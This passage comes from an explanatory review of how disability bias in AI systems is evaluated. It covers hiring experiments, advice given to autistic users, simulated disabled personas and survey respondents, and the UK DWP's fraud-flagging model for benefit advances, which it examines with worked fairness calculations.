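The comparison is loose, though, because the employers were filling real vacancies and could reject every applicant, while the models had to pick one of two. The applicants in the American experiment named a specific condition, while the models were given only a general statement of disability. A model's bias may also be harder to avoid, since someone rejected by one prejudiced recruiter can apply elsewhere, but if many employers use the same model, the applicant will face the same penalty at each of them.

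### Demeaning reasons for hiring someone

A model can select a disabled candidate and still describe the person in a degrading way. In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) asked six models to write conversations between two hiring managers about a candidate for a job as a teacher or software developer. The candidates were blind or autistic or had cerebral palsy, and the researchers combined these disabilities with different genders, nationalities and Indian castes. They labelled 2,820 conversations for eight kinds of harmful language, such as treating a candidate as helpless, as an inspiration to others, or as useful mainly for diversity targets.

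At least one kind appeared in 99.7% of the conversations about disabled candidates, compared with 43.3% of those about a candidate with no stated identity. Four widely used moderation tools flagged none of them. In one conversation, the managers favoured a blind teacher because of the message it would send to pupils, which would count as a success in a test that measured only selection rates.

Conversations about blind candidates dwelt on whether they could use the right technology, while those about autistic candidates described them as extraordinarily focused. Three kinds of harm that can affect any marginalised group became 10% to 51% more common when the candidate was also a woman, transgender or a Dalit (a member of the castes at the bottom of the Indian hierarchy). They became only 6% more common when the candidate also had a dominant identity, such as being a man or a Brahmin. Wang,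 Shen and Thaler found that the effects of disability, race and gender on selection added up but did not compound.

The 99.7% figure calls for some caution because the definitions are broad. They cover a remark that with the right tools disabled people "can be just as productive as anyone else", on the grounds that it presents technology as a cure for disability. The 43.3% figure for candidates with no stated identity also suggests that the labels pick up things other than prejudice. GPT-5 applied most of the labels, and its agreement with human experts ranged from fair to very good depending on the category. The five categories specific to disability appeared in nearly every conversation about a disabled candidate, so they do little to distinguish better models from worse ones.

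### Different results for different disabilities

*AccessEval* (Panda, Agarwal and Patel, 2025) compared nine types of disability across 21 models, using pairs of everyday questions about subjects such as education, money and travel. A pair might consist of a neutral question about how parents can support their children's education at home and the same question about children with vision impairments. The table shows how often the answer to the question mentioning a disability scored at least 5% worse.

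| Type of disability | More negative tone | Lower quality |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing | 67% | 42% |
| Mobility | 62% | 42% |
| Speech | 60% | 48% |
| Sensory and cognitive | 56% | 36% |
| Neurological | 55% | 43% |
| Vision | 52% | 37% |
| Genetic and developmental | 51% | 41% |
| Learning | 49% | 37% |
| Mental health and behavioural | 44% | 37% |

These percentages count answers that got worse, without subtracting those that got better. Random variation alone could make nearly half the answers worse. The paired questions also call for different answers, which a strict paired test would avoid. The tone score comes from a tool that rates individual words, so an accurate answer about barriers may score as more negative than one about homework in general because it contains more negative words.

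Models recommended screen readers to deaf people and captions to blind people. These mistakes are more convincing than the scores because the advice is bad however tone is measured.

Which disabilities fare better or worse also depends on the test. Questions about mental health had the smallest change in tone, but GPT-4 ranked the CV that mentioned depression first in only two of ten trials. An evaluator cannot assume that a result for one disability, or for the word "disabled", applies to another disability or task.

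### Applicants who don't say they are disabled

These hiring tests measure the reaction to a stated disability, and most disabled applicants would never trigger it. Glazko and colleagues point out that applicants rarely state a disability outright on their CVs, and some of the researchers had been advised to leave such items off. Wang, Shen and Thaler compared candidates who reported a disability with candidates who reported having none, but a typical real CV contains neither statement.

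Some job application forms ask about disability. In *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025) gave five fairly small models three candidates with the same name and similar qualifications, who had answered a disability question with "yes", "no" or "I do not want to answer". All five models chose the "no" candidate most often. Two favored the candidate who declined to answer over the one who said yes, while GPT-4o-mini did the reverse, so declining protected applicants only partly. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to real hiring, because the models had almost nothing else to base a choice on.

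An employer could prevent this harm by deleting the answers before they reach the model. The system would then pass any test based on disability statements, but it could still reject Trewin's five applicants for answering slowly or penalise someone for a year away from work. In the study by Wang, Shen and Thaler, one year less work experience reduced a candidate's selections by about two fifths, compared with 6% for stating a disability. An applicant who lost that year to medical treatment would face the larger reduction even without stating a disability.

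Giving both candidates the same qualifications is the right way to detect prejudice against a label, but it leaves out the harm caused by gaps in qualifications, which Glazko and colleagues note many disabled job seekers have because of unequal opportunities. Prejudice and missing qualifications can also combine. The disability penalty was about 7% for candidates with work experience and 11% for those with none, who were already much less likely to get the job.

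### Testing indirect cues

A more realistic test would replace the stated disability with cues that often accompany one, such as a career break, part-time work, unusual phrasing or a slow response. Each cue would need its own comparison. For example, an evaluator could give one candidate a year's break for illness, another a year's break for travel and a third no break. Comparing the first two would show the effect of illness as the reason for a break, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the break itself. Testing response times would require access to a system that records them, since they don't appear on a CV.

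Some studies test indirect cues but do not connect them to disability. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) gave models interview answers with the same content in hesitant or confident wording, and the models consistently marked down the hesitant ones. Evaluators could adapt this test to communication styles common among autistic people or people who stutter. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, and all ten leaned towards yes. A model that gives this answer might still rank a CV with a gap lower.

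The best template comes from research on gender and race. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 CVs and asked five models to estimate a salary. The models gave male versions 1% to 2.8% more on average, which shows that a group can do well in selection tests and badly on pay. The researchers then varied the name, title and pronouns separately from descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic". Masculine wording raised the estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and recruiter role, while a male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four. They also checked whether models could recognise each group from its cues. A disability test would need the same check, because a model might mark down a career break without inferring illness from it.

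To turn the effect of a cue into a gap between groups, an evaluator also needs to know how common the cue is. If the cue lowers everyone's selection rate by the same amount, then

gap = (share of disabled applicants with the cue − share of other applicants with the cue) × drop in selection rate.

Suppose a career break lowers the selection rate from 30% to 20%, and 25% of disabled applicants but 10% of other applicants have had one. The break then lowers the selection rate of disabled applicants by 0.15 × 10, or 1.5 percentage points, relative to other applicants. A paired test can measure the 10-point drop, but the 25% and 10% have to come from real people whose disability status the evaluator knows. A test with indirect cues therefore still needs the disability data that inventing candidates had made unnecessary.

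## Simulated disabled users compared with real ones

The invented job candidates were test input for a hiring system. A language model can also play a disabled person and answer questions in place of a real respondent. Both methods use synthetic personas, but evidence that one works is not evidence that the other does. If a hiring system marks down a CV that mentions blindness, the evaluator has learned how the system behaves, even though the candidate doesn't exist. But if a model playing a blind applicant answers that a form was easy to use, the evaluator learns something about the form only if real blind applicants would agree.

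### Asking for advice with and without mentioning autism

Some autistic people ask chatbots for advice about friends, colleagues and dating, and some mention their autism, hoping for a more relevant answer. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, used a paired test to measure how mentioning autism changes the advice. They took 12 common stereotypes about autistic people from earlier research and wrote a dilemma for each, with two reasonable options. For the stereotype that autistic people are introverted, a tired worker asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or politely decline.

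Six language models each wrote 20 variations of every dilemma, for a total of 120 per stereotype. Each model then had to choose an option in every variation for four kinds of user: one who gave no self-description, one who disclosed autism, one who claimed the stereotypical trait and one who claimed the opposite trait. Ten repetitions of each choice produced about 345,000 responses.

The two trait versions test whether a dilemma can detect the stereotype. If a model gives introverted and outgoing users the same advice, its advice to autistic users cannot show whether it assumes they are introverted. The trait changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of stereotype and model.

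This check also helps interpret cases where disclosing autism had no effect. Models told users who called themselves unintelligent to give up on a hard problem 67% of the time, compared with 44% for users who called themselves intelligent. Disclosing autism raised the rate only from 59% to 60%, which is good evidence that the models didn't treat autistic users as unintelligent. Disclosure also had little effect on whether models advised pointing out a colleague's mistake, a dilemma about the stereotype that autistic people are mean. But only two models changed their advice in response to that trait, so the lack of an effect is uninformative.

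Disclosure changed the advice significantly in 36 of the 72 combinations. Four stereotypes showed an effect in at least five of the six models. The table gives the average across all six, calculated from the published counts.

| Stereotype | Cautious advice | No self-description | Autistic | Stereotypical trait | Opposite trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introverted | Decline an invitation | 35% | 74% | 55% | 19% |
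| Obsessive | Stick with a favourite | 42% | 82% | 69% | 31% |
| Aromantic (uninterested in romance) | Stay single for now | 34% | 46% | 54% | 33% |
| Dangerous | Avoid a confrontation | 36% | 43% | 44% | 45% |

Wohn and colleagues also report φ, a measure of effect size that runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Across the models, φ for disclosure ranged from 0.28 to 0.59 for invitations and from 0.37 to 0.55 for favourites. It was much smaller for romance (0.03 to 0.20) and confrontation (0.03 to 0.13). The largest change was in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which recommended declining an invitation 16% of the time without disclosure and 74% with it.

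For invitations and favourites, disclosing autism had a larger effect than claiming the stereotypical trait. A user who wanted to stay home would get more support by mentioning autism than shyness.

The evidence about the "dangerous" stereotype is much weaker. Users who called themselves dangerous and users who called themselves calm received almost the same advice on average, and both received more cautious advice than users who said nothing about themselves. Models may become more cautious about confrontation whenever users describe themselves, which an evaluator could test by adding an irrelevant statement, such as "I am left-handed". Two models, Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-V3, advised confronting someone more often when users claimed to be dangerous, but less often when users disclosed autism. The models' greater caution with autistic users therefore doesn't show that it came from a stereotype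 of them as dangerous.

Stereotypes explain only part of the effect elsewhere too. Wohn and colleagues checked whether the trait changed the advice most in the same dilemmas as disclosing autism did. The average correlation for each model was between 0.01 and 0.33. They suggest that models also treat autism as a medical problem and give users answers that autistic people supposedly want to hear.

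The test has several limits. Models wrote the dilemmas, and real users rarely ask for just a choice between A and B. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may give different advice.

### What autistic people thought of the advice

Wohn and colleagues showed examples of the differences to 11 autistic adults in the United States. The lead researcher, who is also autistic, conducted the interviews.

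The participants disagreed about the cautious advice. One woman appreciated it because she didn't want a chatbot to push her into something that would lead to burnout. Another thought it might make her more confident in her own judgement. A man objected that it told autistic people to hold back and blend in: "It's not helping you be you." When a model advised against asking someone out, one participant was furious, while another thought the advice made some sense. Others found the advice infantilizing. One man thought a reply was so cold that it seemed meant for Spock, the unemotional half-alien in *Star Trek*.

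Some participants liked one piece of cautious advice and disliked another. Several preferred the style of the answers given after disclosure, which were more specific and included concrete steps. Some, though, thought it condescending to assume that autistic people need extra help. Most said they would still tell a chatbot about their autism if they wanted this kind of advice.

Participants' opinions also depended on how the researchers presented the results. Many who first saw only a bar chart assumed the model was being condescending, then judged it more kindly after reading its explanation. Their opinions are therefore harder to use as a measure of harm, since a model can give a considerate explanation for bad advice.

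Eleven people are too few to estimate how many autistic users would welcome the caution. All eleven had a formal diagnosis, so the interviews leave out the many autistic adults without one. The interviews do show that autistic people can disagree about whether the same measured difference is a fault.

### When a difference is unfair

In a hiring test, the two CVs describe equally qualified candidates, so a lower score for the disabled candidate is hard to defend. Requests for advice are different because people who mention their autism usually want it to affect the answer. A model that ignored it would treat everyone the same but might serve autistic users badly.

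Suppose 100 autistic users ask a model whether to accept an invitation, and half would be better off resting and half would be better off going. The model tells about 35 of them to decline if they don't mention their autism and about 74 if they do, based on the averages in the study. The quality of the advice after disclosure depends on which 74 people it tells to decline.

| Who is told to decline after disclosure | Told to decline, better off resting | Told to decline, better off going | Users who get suitable advice |
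|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who needs rest, plus 24 others | 50 | 24 | 76 |
| The same share of both halves | 37 | 37 | 50 |
| Everyone who should go, plus 24 others | 24 | 50 | 24 |

Disclosure raises the share of people told to decline by 39 percentage points in every row, but the number who then get suitable advice ranges from 24 to 76. If the model chose the 35 people it told to decline before disclosure without regard to their needs, 50 people received suitable advice at that stage. The same 39-point gap could therefore mean that disclosure helped, harmed or made no difference overall.

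A paired test cannot distinguish these cases, because an invented user has no needs beyond those in the prompt. The evaluator has to ask real autistic people what advice would suit them, preferably about situations they have faced. No large dataset of autistic and non-autistic people's judgements of chatbot responses exists yet, and Wohn and colleagues call for one.

Some differences in advice are easier to judge because they rest on a false assumption. Research cited by Wohn and colleagues found that autistic people are about as interested in romance as other people but have fewer opportunities for it. Advising them more often to stay single is therefore hard to justify as personalization, and it could reduce their opportunities further. It is harder to object to advising a tired autistic person to skip a social event, since some autistic people do find such events exhausting.

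Participants suggested describing specific traits or needs instead of only stating a diagnosis. Wohn and colleagues also propose a setting that lets users choose how cautious the advice should be, and a display of how often the model would recommend each option. These features would let users correct a poor assumption, but they require more effort from people who came for help and may not know what kind they want.

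### Social media posts by models and by disabled people

Asking real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried using models as respondents. In *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles*, Bombieri, Ponzetto and Rospocher (2026) tested how well models portray disabled people's lives. They told three models to imagine being a person with a disability and write a social media post introducing themselves and sharing, for example, their emotions or activities that day. The prompts covered autism, blindness, deafness, cerebral palsy, depression and disability in general. They compared the models' 1,080 posts with about 1,250 posts by disabled people from six Reddit forums on the same subjects.

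The models' posts were far too cheerful. A program that scores the emotional tone of words rated 96% to 99.7% of each model's posts as positive and 53% of the Reddit posts as negative. A second program found signs of moderate or severe depression in 47% of the Reddit posts. It found no such signs in any of GPT-4o-mini's 360 posts, even though 60 of them were supposed to come from someone with depression.

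The posts also differed in subject matter. Words such as "community", "inclusion" and "journey" were typical of the models' posts, while "job", "pain" and "doctor" were typical of the Reddit posts. The models' posts often described a challenge that led to personal growth and then to acceptance, but many of the Reddit posts described exhaustion or frustration with no such resolution.

The comparison probably exaggerates how unrealistic the models are. People often go to a forum because they have a problem, and about a sixth of the Reddit posts came from a forum about depression. Bombieri and colleagues reply that, by their own descriptions, the forums are for sharing experiences and making friends, not specifically for complaining. But the models were asked to introduce themselves to strangers, and a post like that is likely to be more upbeat than a request for help. Like the volunteers for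 the Speech Accessibility Project, people who post on these forums may differ from other disabled people.

The models were also almost always positive when asked to write as "a person", which means much of the cheerfulness had nothing to do with disability. To measure what disability added, the researchers would also have needed Reddit posts by people in general. Compared with the posts the models wrote as "a person", those they wrote as a disabled person contained more words linked to sadness and fewer linked to joy, and were less likely to mention careers, adventures or dinner. The models therefore made disabled people sound happier than the Reddit users, but also more defined by disability than the people in the models' other posts.

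The study tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash from 2024 and Mixtral 8x7B from 2023, so its exact percentages are a poor guide to current models. It is still a good reason to check a new model before using it as a respondent. If a simulated applicant describes every difficulty as a chance to grow, an evaluator asking about a hiring test may never learn that the test was impossible to finish.

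### A persona with Down syndrome

Giving a model better information doesn't necessarily make it a realistic respondent. In *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied Persona-L, a system that lets designers chat with an invented person with Down syndrome. Before each reply, it retrieves relevant material from a collection of public sources about people's lives. The researchers asked ten family caregivers and professionals, including speech therapists, to create personas and chat with one.

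Participants found the content largely accurate. The personas mentioned suitable kinds of support, such as visual schedules and checklists, and plausible interests such as cooking and Taylor Swift. But their replies were too long and polished, and followed a fixed pattern of an answer, a reason and a question in return. The personas were also constantly happy, which several participants recognised as a common stereotype of people with Down syndrome, who feel frustration, boredom and sadness like everyone else.

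Wu and colleagues had added a program to detect stereotypes. It scored 99% for Down syndrome stereotypes on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but the test data contained only 34 examples of them, and GPT-4 had generated most of the wider dataset by expanding 30 sentences. The program also judged one sentence at a time, whereas many of the problems participants noticed came from the tone of the whole conversation. Other problems came from the interface, which did not allow personas older than 40 because the source material covered people aged 10 to 40. Some participants took this limit to imply that people with Down syndrome die young.

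No people with Down syndrome judged the personas. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that caregivers can report accurately on several aspects of quality of life, but caregivers may also hold stereotypes. One caregiver thought that few people with Down syndrome could work as waiters or in customer service, and another doubted that they were good at teamwork. These opinions may reflect experience, low expectations or both. An evaluator who corrected the personas to match these opinions could replace a model's stereotypes with a caregiver's.

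### Simulated survey answers and simple predictions

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, ran a larger test using ordinary survey questions, for which the real answers are available. They gave four models the demographic details of real respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The questions came from two surveys, one on social attitudes in the United States and one on values in 63 countries.

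The researchers compared the language models with a simple lookup table that predicted each person's answer to be the most common one among other respondents with similar demographics. On the US survey, the best language model and the table were each right 58.9% of the time, and a standard statistical model was right 62.2% of the time. On the international survey, the best language model was right 27.7% of the time, against 38.8% for the table. Giving partial credit for answers close to the correct one did not change the conclusion.

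The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Chen, Zhu and Zheng measured how much of the variation in answers each demographic attribute explained:

η² = variation between groups ÷ total variation.

Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. A figure of 100% would mean that everyone in a political group gave the same answer and the groups differed. In the international survey, views on the government's responsibility to provide for people differed by less than 5 percentage points between people with different levels of education, but by 74 points in the answers Claude Sonnet 4.6 simulated.

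Claude Sonnet 4.6, a more capable model released in 2026, exaggerated group differences more than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Reversing the order of the answer options, which should not matter, changed about 10% of the two models' predictions on the US survey.

The models did much better at estimating the overall distribution of answers, especially when the researchers asked for the probability of each answer instead of a single choice. An evaluator could therefore see that a simulation matches the whole population and wrongly conclude that its results for each group are reliable too.

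Neither survey test included disability among the demographic details, so the size of any exaggeration for disabled people is unknown. If it resembled Sonnet 4.6's results on the US survey, where the typical gap between groups was 2.3 times its real size, a real 10-point difference between disabled and non-disabled applicants would appear as 23 points. A proxy with random errors would shrink the gap instead. An evaluator who used both methods could not expect the errors to cancel out, because the size of each would be unknown.

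Other studies also found simulated respondents unreliable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning of questions. The models' answers then diverged from people's, even for a model trained on psychological data. They recommend checking models against human answers for every new use. In *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, Gröner and Chiou (2026) compared GPT-4o with 30 people and found signs of bias and a lack of depth in the model's writing and judgements. They present their study as an example of the difficulties of simulation and draw no general conclusion for or against it.

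### The best case for simulation

A survey of disabled people can take months and cost thousands of dollars, while a model can simulate hundreds of responses in minutes. Evaluators can also repeat the questions after every change to a system without tiring anyone, intruding on their privacy or making them recount painful experiences. This matters for disabled people, especially those with rare conditions, because researchers may ask the same few people to take part repeatedly.

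The tests so far also used fairly simple personas. Chen, Zhu and Zheng limit their conclusions to models given only demographic details, and acknowledge that richer descriptions or further training might improve the results. *Large Language Models as Simulative Agents for Neurodivergent Adult Psychometric Profiles* (2026) describes earlier work in which simulations based on real individuals predicted personality test scores more accurately than simulations based on demographics alone. This approach is promising, but it requires collecting detailed information from those individuals first. It might reduce the number of questions disabled people have to answer, but it could not represent people the researchers never reached.

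Simulation is easiest to justify as a way to find hypotheses. An evaluator could ask a model to go through an online hiring test as a screen-reader user and list anything that might cause trouble. If the list includes a timer that might run out before the software has read the question aloud, the evaluator can check the timer and then ask real screen-reader users. A false suggestion wastes only the time needed to check it. Simulation is much less useful for showing that a test is fair, because the model may miss real difficulties.

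### A model of the task instead of the person

Beckefeld and Detjen (2026), in *NeuroDivSim*, propose a more modest kind of simulation, which they do not claim represents anyone's views. Their tool is meant to help designers make decisions in the time between tests with real users. A designer describes a situation, such as booking a hotel on a laptop in a noisy office, and can add a screenshot. A language model turns this into a list of steps and scores from 0 to 100 for features such as the amount of reading, screen clutter and distraction. The designer can correct any of the steps or scores before the simulation starts.

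The language model then has no further role. Fixed rules calculate how attention, fatigue and reading speed change during each step. The rules have three settings, a general one and two based on research about ADHD and dyslexia respectively, and each run uses one of them. The same inputs always give the same result, so any difference between two runs comes from an assumption that the designer can see and change. For example, if attention drops while the user fills in the search form, the tool may suggest making the next action clearer.

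In the hotel example, the booking took 373 simulated seconds with the general setting, 389 with the dyslexia setting and 399 with the ADHD setting. These differences follow from numerical values that Beckefeld and Detjen chose by judgement. They did not calibrate the values against the behaviour of real users, so the results do not show that people with ADHD take 7% longer to book a hotel.

Ten people with experience in software or interface design tried an earlier version. On average, they rated their understanding of its purpose 4.8 out of 5, although some struggled to interpret its results. The trial did not test whether the tool led to better designs or whether its warnings matched the problems neurodivergent users have.

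Designers can inspect the tool's assumptions, but those assumptions may still be wrong, and Beckefeld and Detjen warn that precise-looking scores and settings named after diagnoses could encourage stereotypes or too much trust in the tool. They say that nobody should use it to certify a product as accessible, to rank groups of people or as a substitute for research with neurodivergent people. Within those limits, the tool has an advantage over a chatbot that plays a person with ADHD, because a designer who doubts one of the tool's warnings can trace it to a particular step and assumption, then ask people with ADHD whether that assumption is true for them.

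## Fraud checks on UK benefit advances

In outcome monitoring, the evaluator studies decisions a system has already made about its ordinary users, so they don't need volunteers or invented people. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has done this with a model used to look for fraud in requests for benefit payments. The DWP published results for claimants who reported an illness, but said these could not be used in place of results on disability.

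### How the model works

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. The first payment can take up to six weeks to arrive, so DWP offers new claimants an advance, a loan that it recovers from later payments. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

DWP used to check claimants' circumstances at a face-to-face appointment before paying an advance. After DWP opened online applications, the National Audit Office estimated that fraudsters had made about 100,000 claims in 18 months. DWP has since introduced several controls, including the model. It went live in May 2022, according to *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025), which draws on DWP's answers to freedom of information requests.

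DWP trained the model on the outcomes of past requests. The model uses details of a new claim to estimate the probability that the request is fraudulent, and flags the riskiest requests for a member of staff, who decides whether to pay. According to DWP's December 2025 transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, staff don't see the risk score or know that the model chose the request, and they also receive some randomly chosen requests. The record does not list the claim details the model uses, so outsiders cannot tell whether a reported illness is one of them.

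Flagged requests that staff approve are typically delayed by one day. If staff refuse a request, which counts as upholding the flag, the claimant can appeal or ask again, and their Universal Credit claim continues. DWP argues that checking everyone's evidence before paying would delay payments to every honest claimant.

### Too few answers about disability

DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment published in July, covers requests for advances from April 2024 to March 2025. Age was the only one of the nine characteristics protected by British equality law that DWP measured.

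Universal Credit claimants can answer optional equality questions. DWP analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people answer, and it counts "prefer not to say" as no answer. Fewer than 70% of the flagged claimants gave an answer, so DWP did not use the data.

The missing answers could hide a large difference in either direction. Suppose 20% of claimants are disabled, 60% of flagged claimants answer the disability question, and a fifth of those who answer say yes. Disabled people would make up 12% of flagged claimants if nobody who skipped the question is disabled, and 52% if everyone who skipped it is. The model could therefore be flagging disabled claimants about half as often as other claimants, or more than four times as often.

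If 70% answered instead, the range would still be from about two thirds to about three times as often, so the threshold reduces the problem but does not solve it. DWP could have published the incomplete results with a range like this, which would have been more informative than no result.

It instead used a question from the benefit claim: "Do you have any disabilities, illnesses, or ongoing conditions?" DWP calls a yes a "reported illness". It warns that the answers can include illnesses that don't meet the legal definition of disability, which requires a substantial and long-term effect on everyday activities. For example, someone with a broken wrist might say yes.

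The question has some advantages over those in the disability surveys discussed earlier. It is broad, and claimants have a reason to answer it, since a health condition can affect how much they receive and how much work they must look for. But some people who say yes are probably not disabled in law, which could make a difference in treatment look smaller than it is. A single figure for everyone who says yes could also hide opposite results for different conditions.

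### Two ratios

DWP compared groups using relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = share of one group with an outcome ÷ share of the comparison group with that outcome.

DWP calculated one ratio for how often the model flagged each group and another for how often staff upheld those flags. It used the largest group as the comparison each time. A ratio of 1 means the two groups have the same rate.

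| Group | Compared with | Relative likelihood of a flag | Relative likelihood that staff uphold a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Claiming as a couple | Claiming alone | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
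| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |

The last row covers only 0.1% of the claimants in the data, because people of that age can rarely claim Universal Credit.

With so many requests, even very small differences can be statistically significant. DWP therefore also used the four-fifths rule, which comes from American guidance on hiring, and called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25. Both ratios for reported illness are far outside that range.

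The rule's result can depend on which outcome the evaluator counts. If a model flags 1% of one group and 2% of another, the relative likelihood of a flag is 0.5, a notable difference. The relative likelihood of escaping a flag is 99 ÷ 98, or 1.01, which looks like near equality.

DWP mainly checked whether a group's flag rate and the share of its flags that staff upheld differed from other claimants' in the same direction. It reasoned that a group with less fraud should attract less suspicion. Claimants who reported an illness were flagged less often, and staff upheld a smaller share of those flags, so DWP called the result consistent and a "good" outcome. The model flagged claimants aged 45 and over more often, but staff upheld a smaller share of those flags. DWP concluded that the model was not working as well as expected and promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality.

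The written conclusions also mistakenly describe reported illness as a case where the rate of flags and the chance that a flag is correct are both higher, when they are lower.

### From ratios to people

Agreement in direction gives an evaluator little information about how many honest people the model flags. Calculating that number requires the rates behind the ratios, and DWP did not publish those rates. Suppose the model flags 10% of claimants who report no illness, and staff uphold 60% of those flags. The published ratios then imply that the model flags 3.7% of claimants who report an illness, and that staff uphold 33% of those flags.

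| Per 1,000 claimants | No reported illness | Reported illness |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 37 |
| Flags upheld | 60 | 12 |
| Mistaken flags | 40 | 25 |
| Share of flags that are mistaken | 40% | 67% |

A claimant who reports an illness is less likely than other claimants to be flagged by mistake, but when the model does flag them, it is more likely to be wrong. Both comparisons matter because the number of mistaken flags per 1,000 claimants shows the burden on each group as a whole, while the share of flags that are mistaken shows how much a flag should count against the person who receives it.

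The advantage in mistaken flags per claimant depends on the invented 60%. If staff uphold a share *u* of flags on other claimants, then

mistaken flags per ill claimant ÷ mistaken flags per other claimant = 0.37 × (1 − 0.55*u*) ÷ (1 − *u*).

The share of claimants the model flags cancels out.

| Flags upheld, no reported illness | Flags upheld, reported illness | Mistaken flags per ill claimant, relative to others |
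|---|---|---|
| 20% | 11% | 0.41 |
| 60% | 33% | 0.62 |
| 79% | 43% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 50% | 1.87 |

If staff upheld more than about 79% of flags on other claimants, ill claimants would receive more mistaken flags per person than those others, even though the model flagged them much less often. The two published ratios are therefore consistent with the model wrongly flagging ill claimants either more or less often than others.

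Other evidence suggests that the true figures are nearer the top of the table. DWP's most senior official, Schofield (2025), told MPs in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing* that staff had refused about 7,000 flagged requests in three years. That is roughly 2,300 a year, or about 0.2% of the advances DWP pays. The example's invented rates imply a figure of about 6% for claimants without an illness, so they greatly exaggerate how many people the model affects.

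Staff probably uphold far fewer than 60% of flags too. DWP reports that staff found fraud 2.9 times as often in flagged requests as in a control sample. It also estimates that fraud and error cost at most £60 million of the £800 million in advances, or 7.5%. If the control sample is typical of all requests, and the share of fraudulent requests is similar to the share of money lost, staff would uphold at most about 22% of flags. This estimate is rough because fraudulent requests may be larger or smaller than honest ones, and other controls stop some fraudulent requests.

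If a model flagged 1% of other claimants and 20% of those flags were upheld, it would wrongly flag about 8 in every 1,000 of them, compared with about 3 in every 1,000 claimants who reported an illness. Ill claimants would be better off by this measure, but nearly nine in ten flags on them would be wrong.

DWP could replace these guesses with a short table of counts. In July 2025, an MP asked whether the department collected data on false positives from fraud detection algorithms. The minister's reply, *Social Security Benefits* (Western, 2025), referred to the fairness assessment, which contains ratios but no counts.

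### The outcome test

Another way to interpret the share of flags that staff uphold is the outcome test, which economists developed from Gary Becker's work on discrimination. It compares how often suspicion of each group turns out to be justified. If police officers search drivers from one group on weaker evidence than they require for others, those searches should find illegal goods less often, so a lower success rate suggests that officers are acting on weaker evidence.

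The outcome test would reverse two of DWP's conclusions. DWP called the result for ill claimants good, but staff were only about half as likely to uphold flags on them as on other claimants, which suggests that the model flags them on weaker grounds. DWP also gave nationality as a reason to retrain the model, although staff upheld flags on non-UK nationals about as often as flags on UK nationals, which would pass the test.

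The outcome test can also be wrong, because it averages over everyone the model flags, while the threshold for suspicion affects only people whose risk is close to it. Suppose the model estimates risk correctly and flags every request with at least a 30% chance of fraud, whoever makes it. Suppose also that every flagged request has a risk of either 30% or 90%.

| Per 1,000 claimants | No reported illness | Reported illness |
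|---|---|---|
| Flagged at 30% risk | 50 | 35 |
| Flagged at 90% risk | 50 | 2 |
| Fraudulent requests among those flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 33% |

These are the same rates as in the first invented example, but here the model applies the same threshold to both groups. Flags on ill claimants are wrong more often only because hardly any ill claimants have a very high risk. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

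The outcome test can also miss a double standard. Suppose the model flagged ill claimants whose risk was as low as 10%, and those flagged were 50 people with a 90% risk and 30 with a 10% risk. About 48 of their 80 requests, or 60%, would be fraudulent, the same rate as among other flagged claimants. The test would show no disparity, even though the model flagged 30 ill claimants at a risk too low to flag anyone else.

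A better check would compare people with similar risk scores. If the model gives two groups of claimants a 30% risk, and staff find fraud in 30% of one group but 15% of the other, the model is overestimating risk in the second group. DWP has the scores and staff decisions needed for this. Its control sample also includes requests the model scored as low risk, so DWP could estimate how much fraud the model misses in each group. Splitting a small sample by illness might leave too few cases for a precise estimate, but DWP could combine several years of data.

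### Staff decisions as the measure of truth

All these calculations count every refusal by staff as fraud, but staff can be wrong. Suppose that 4 of the 12 ill claimants whose flags staff upheld in the first example were honest, but too unwell to send the right evidence in time. The true number of mistaken flags would be 29 instead of 25. DWP would count the 4 refusals as successes for the model, even though these claimants suffered more than those who only waited an extra day. Staff might also approve some fraudulent claims because they were reluctant to refuse someone who was ill.

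The same problem affects the model's training. If staff used to refuse some kinds of claimant too readily, the model could learn to flag similar people, and it would appear accurate when staff refused them too.

Hiding the risk score should make staff less likely to defer to the computer (automation bias), but it cannot remove prejudices they already have, because they still see the details of the claim. A second official could review a random sample of refusals without knowing the first decision, which would show how often staff disagree. Successful appeals would be weaker evidence, since a claimant who needs money quickly may ask again instead, and an ill claimant may not have the energy to appeal.

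### The earlier result for disability

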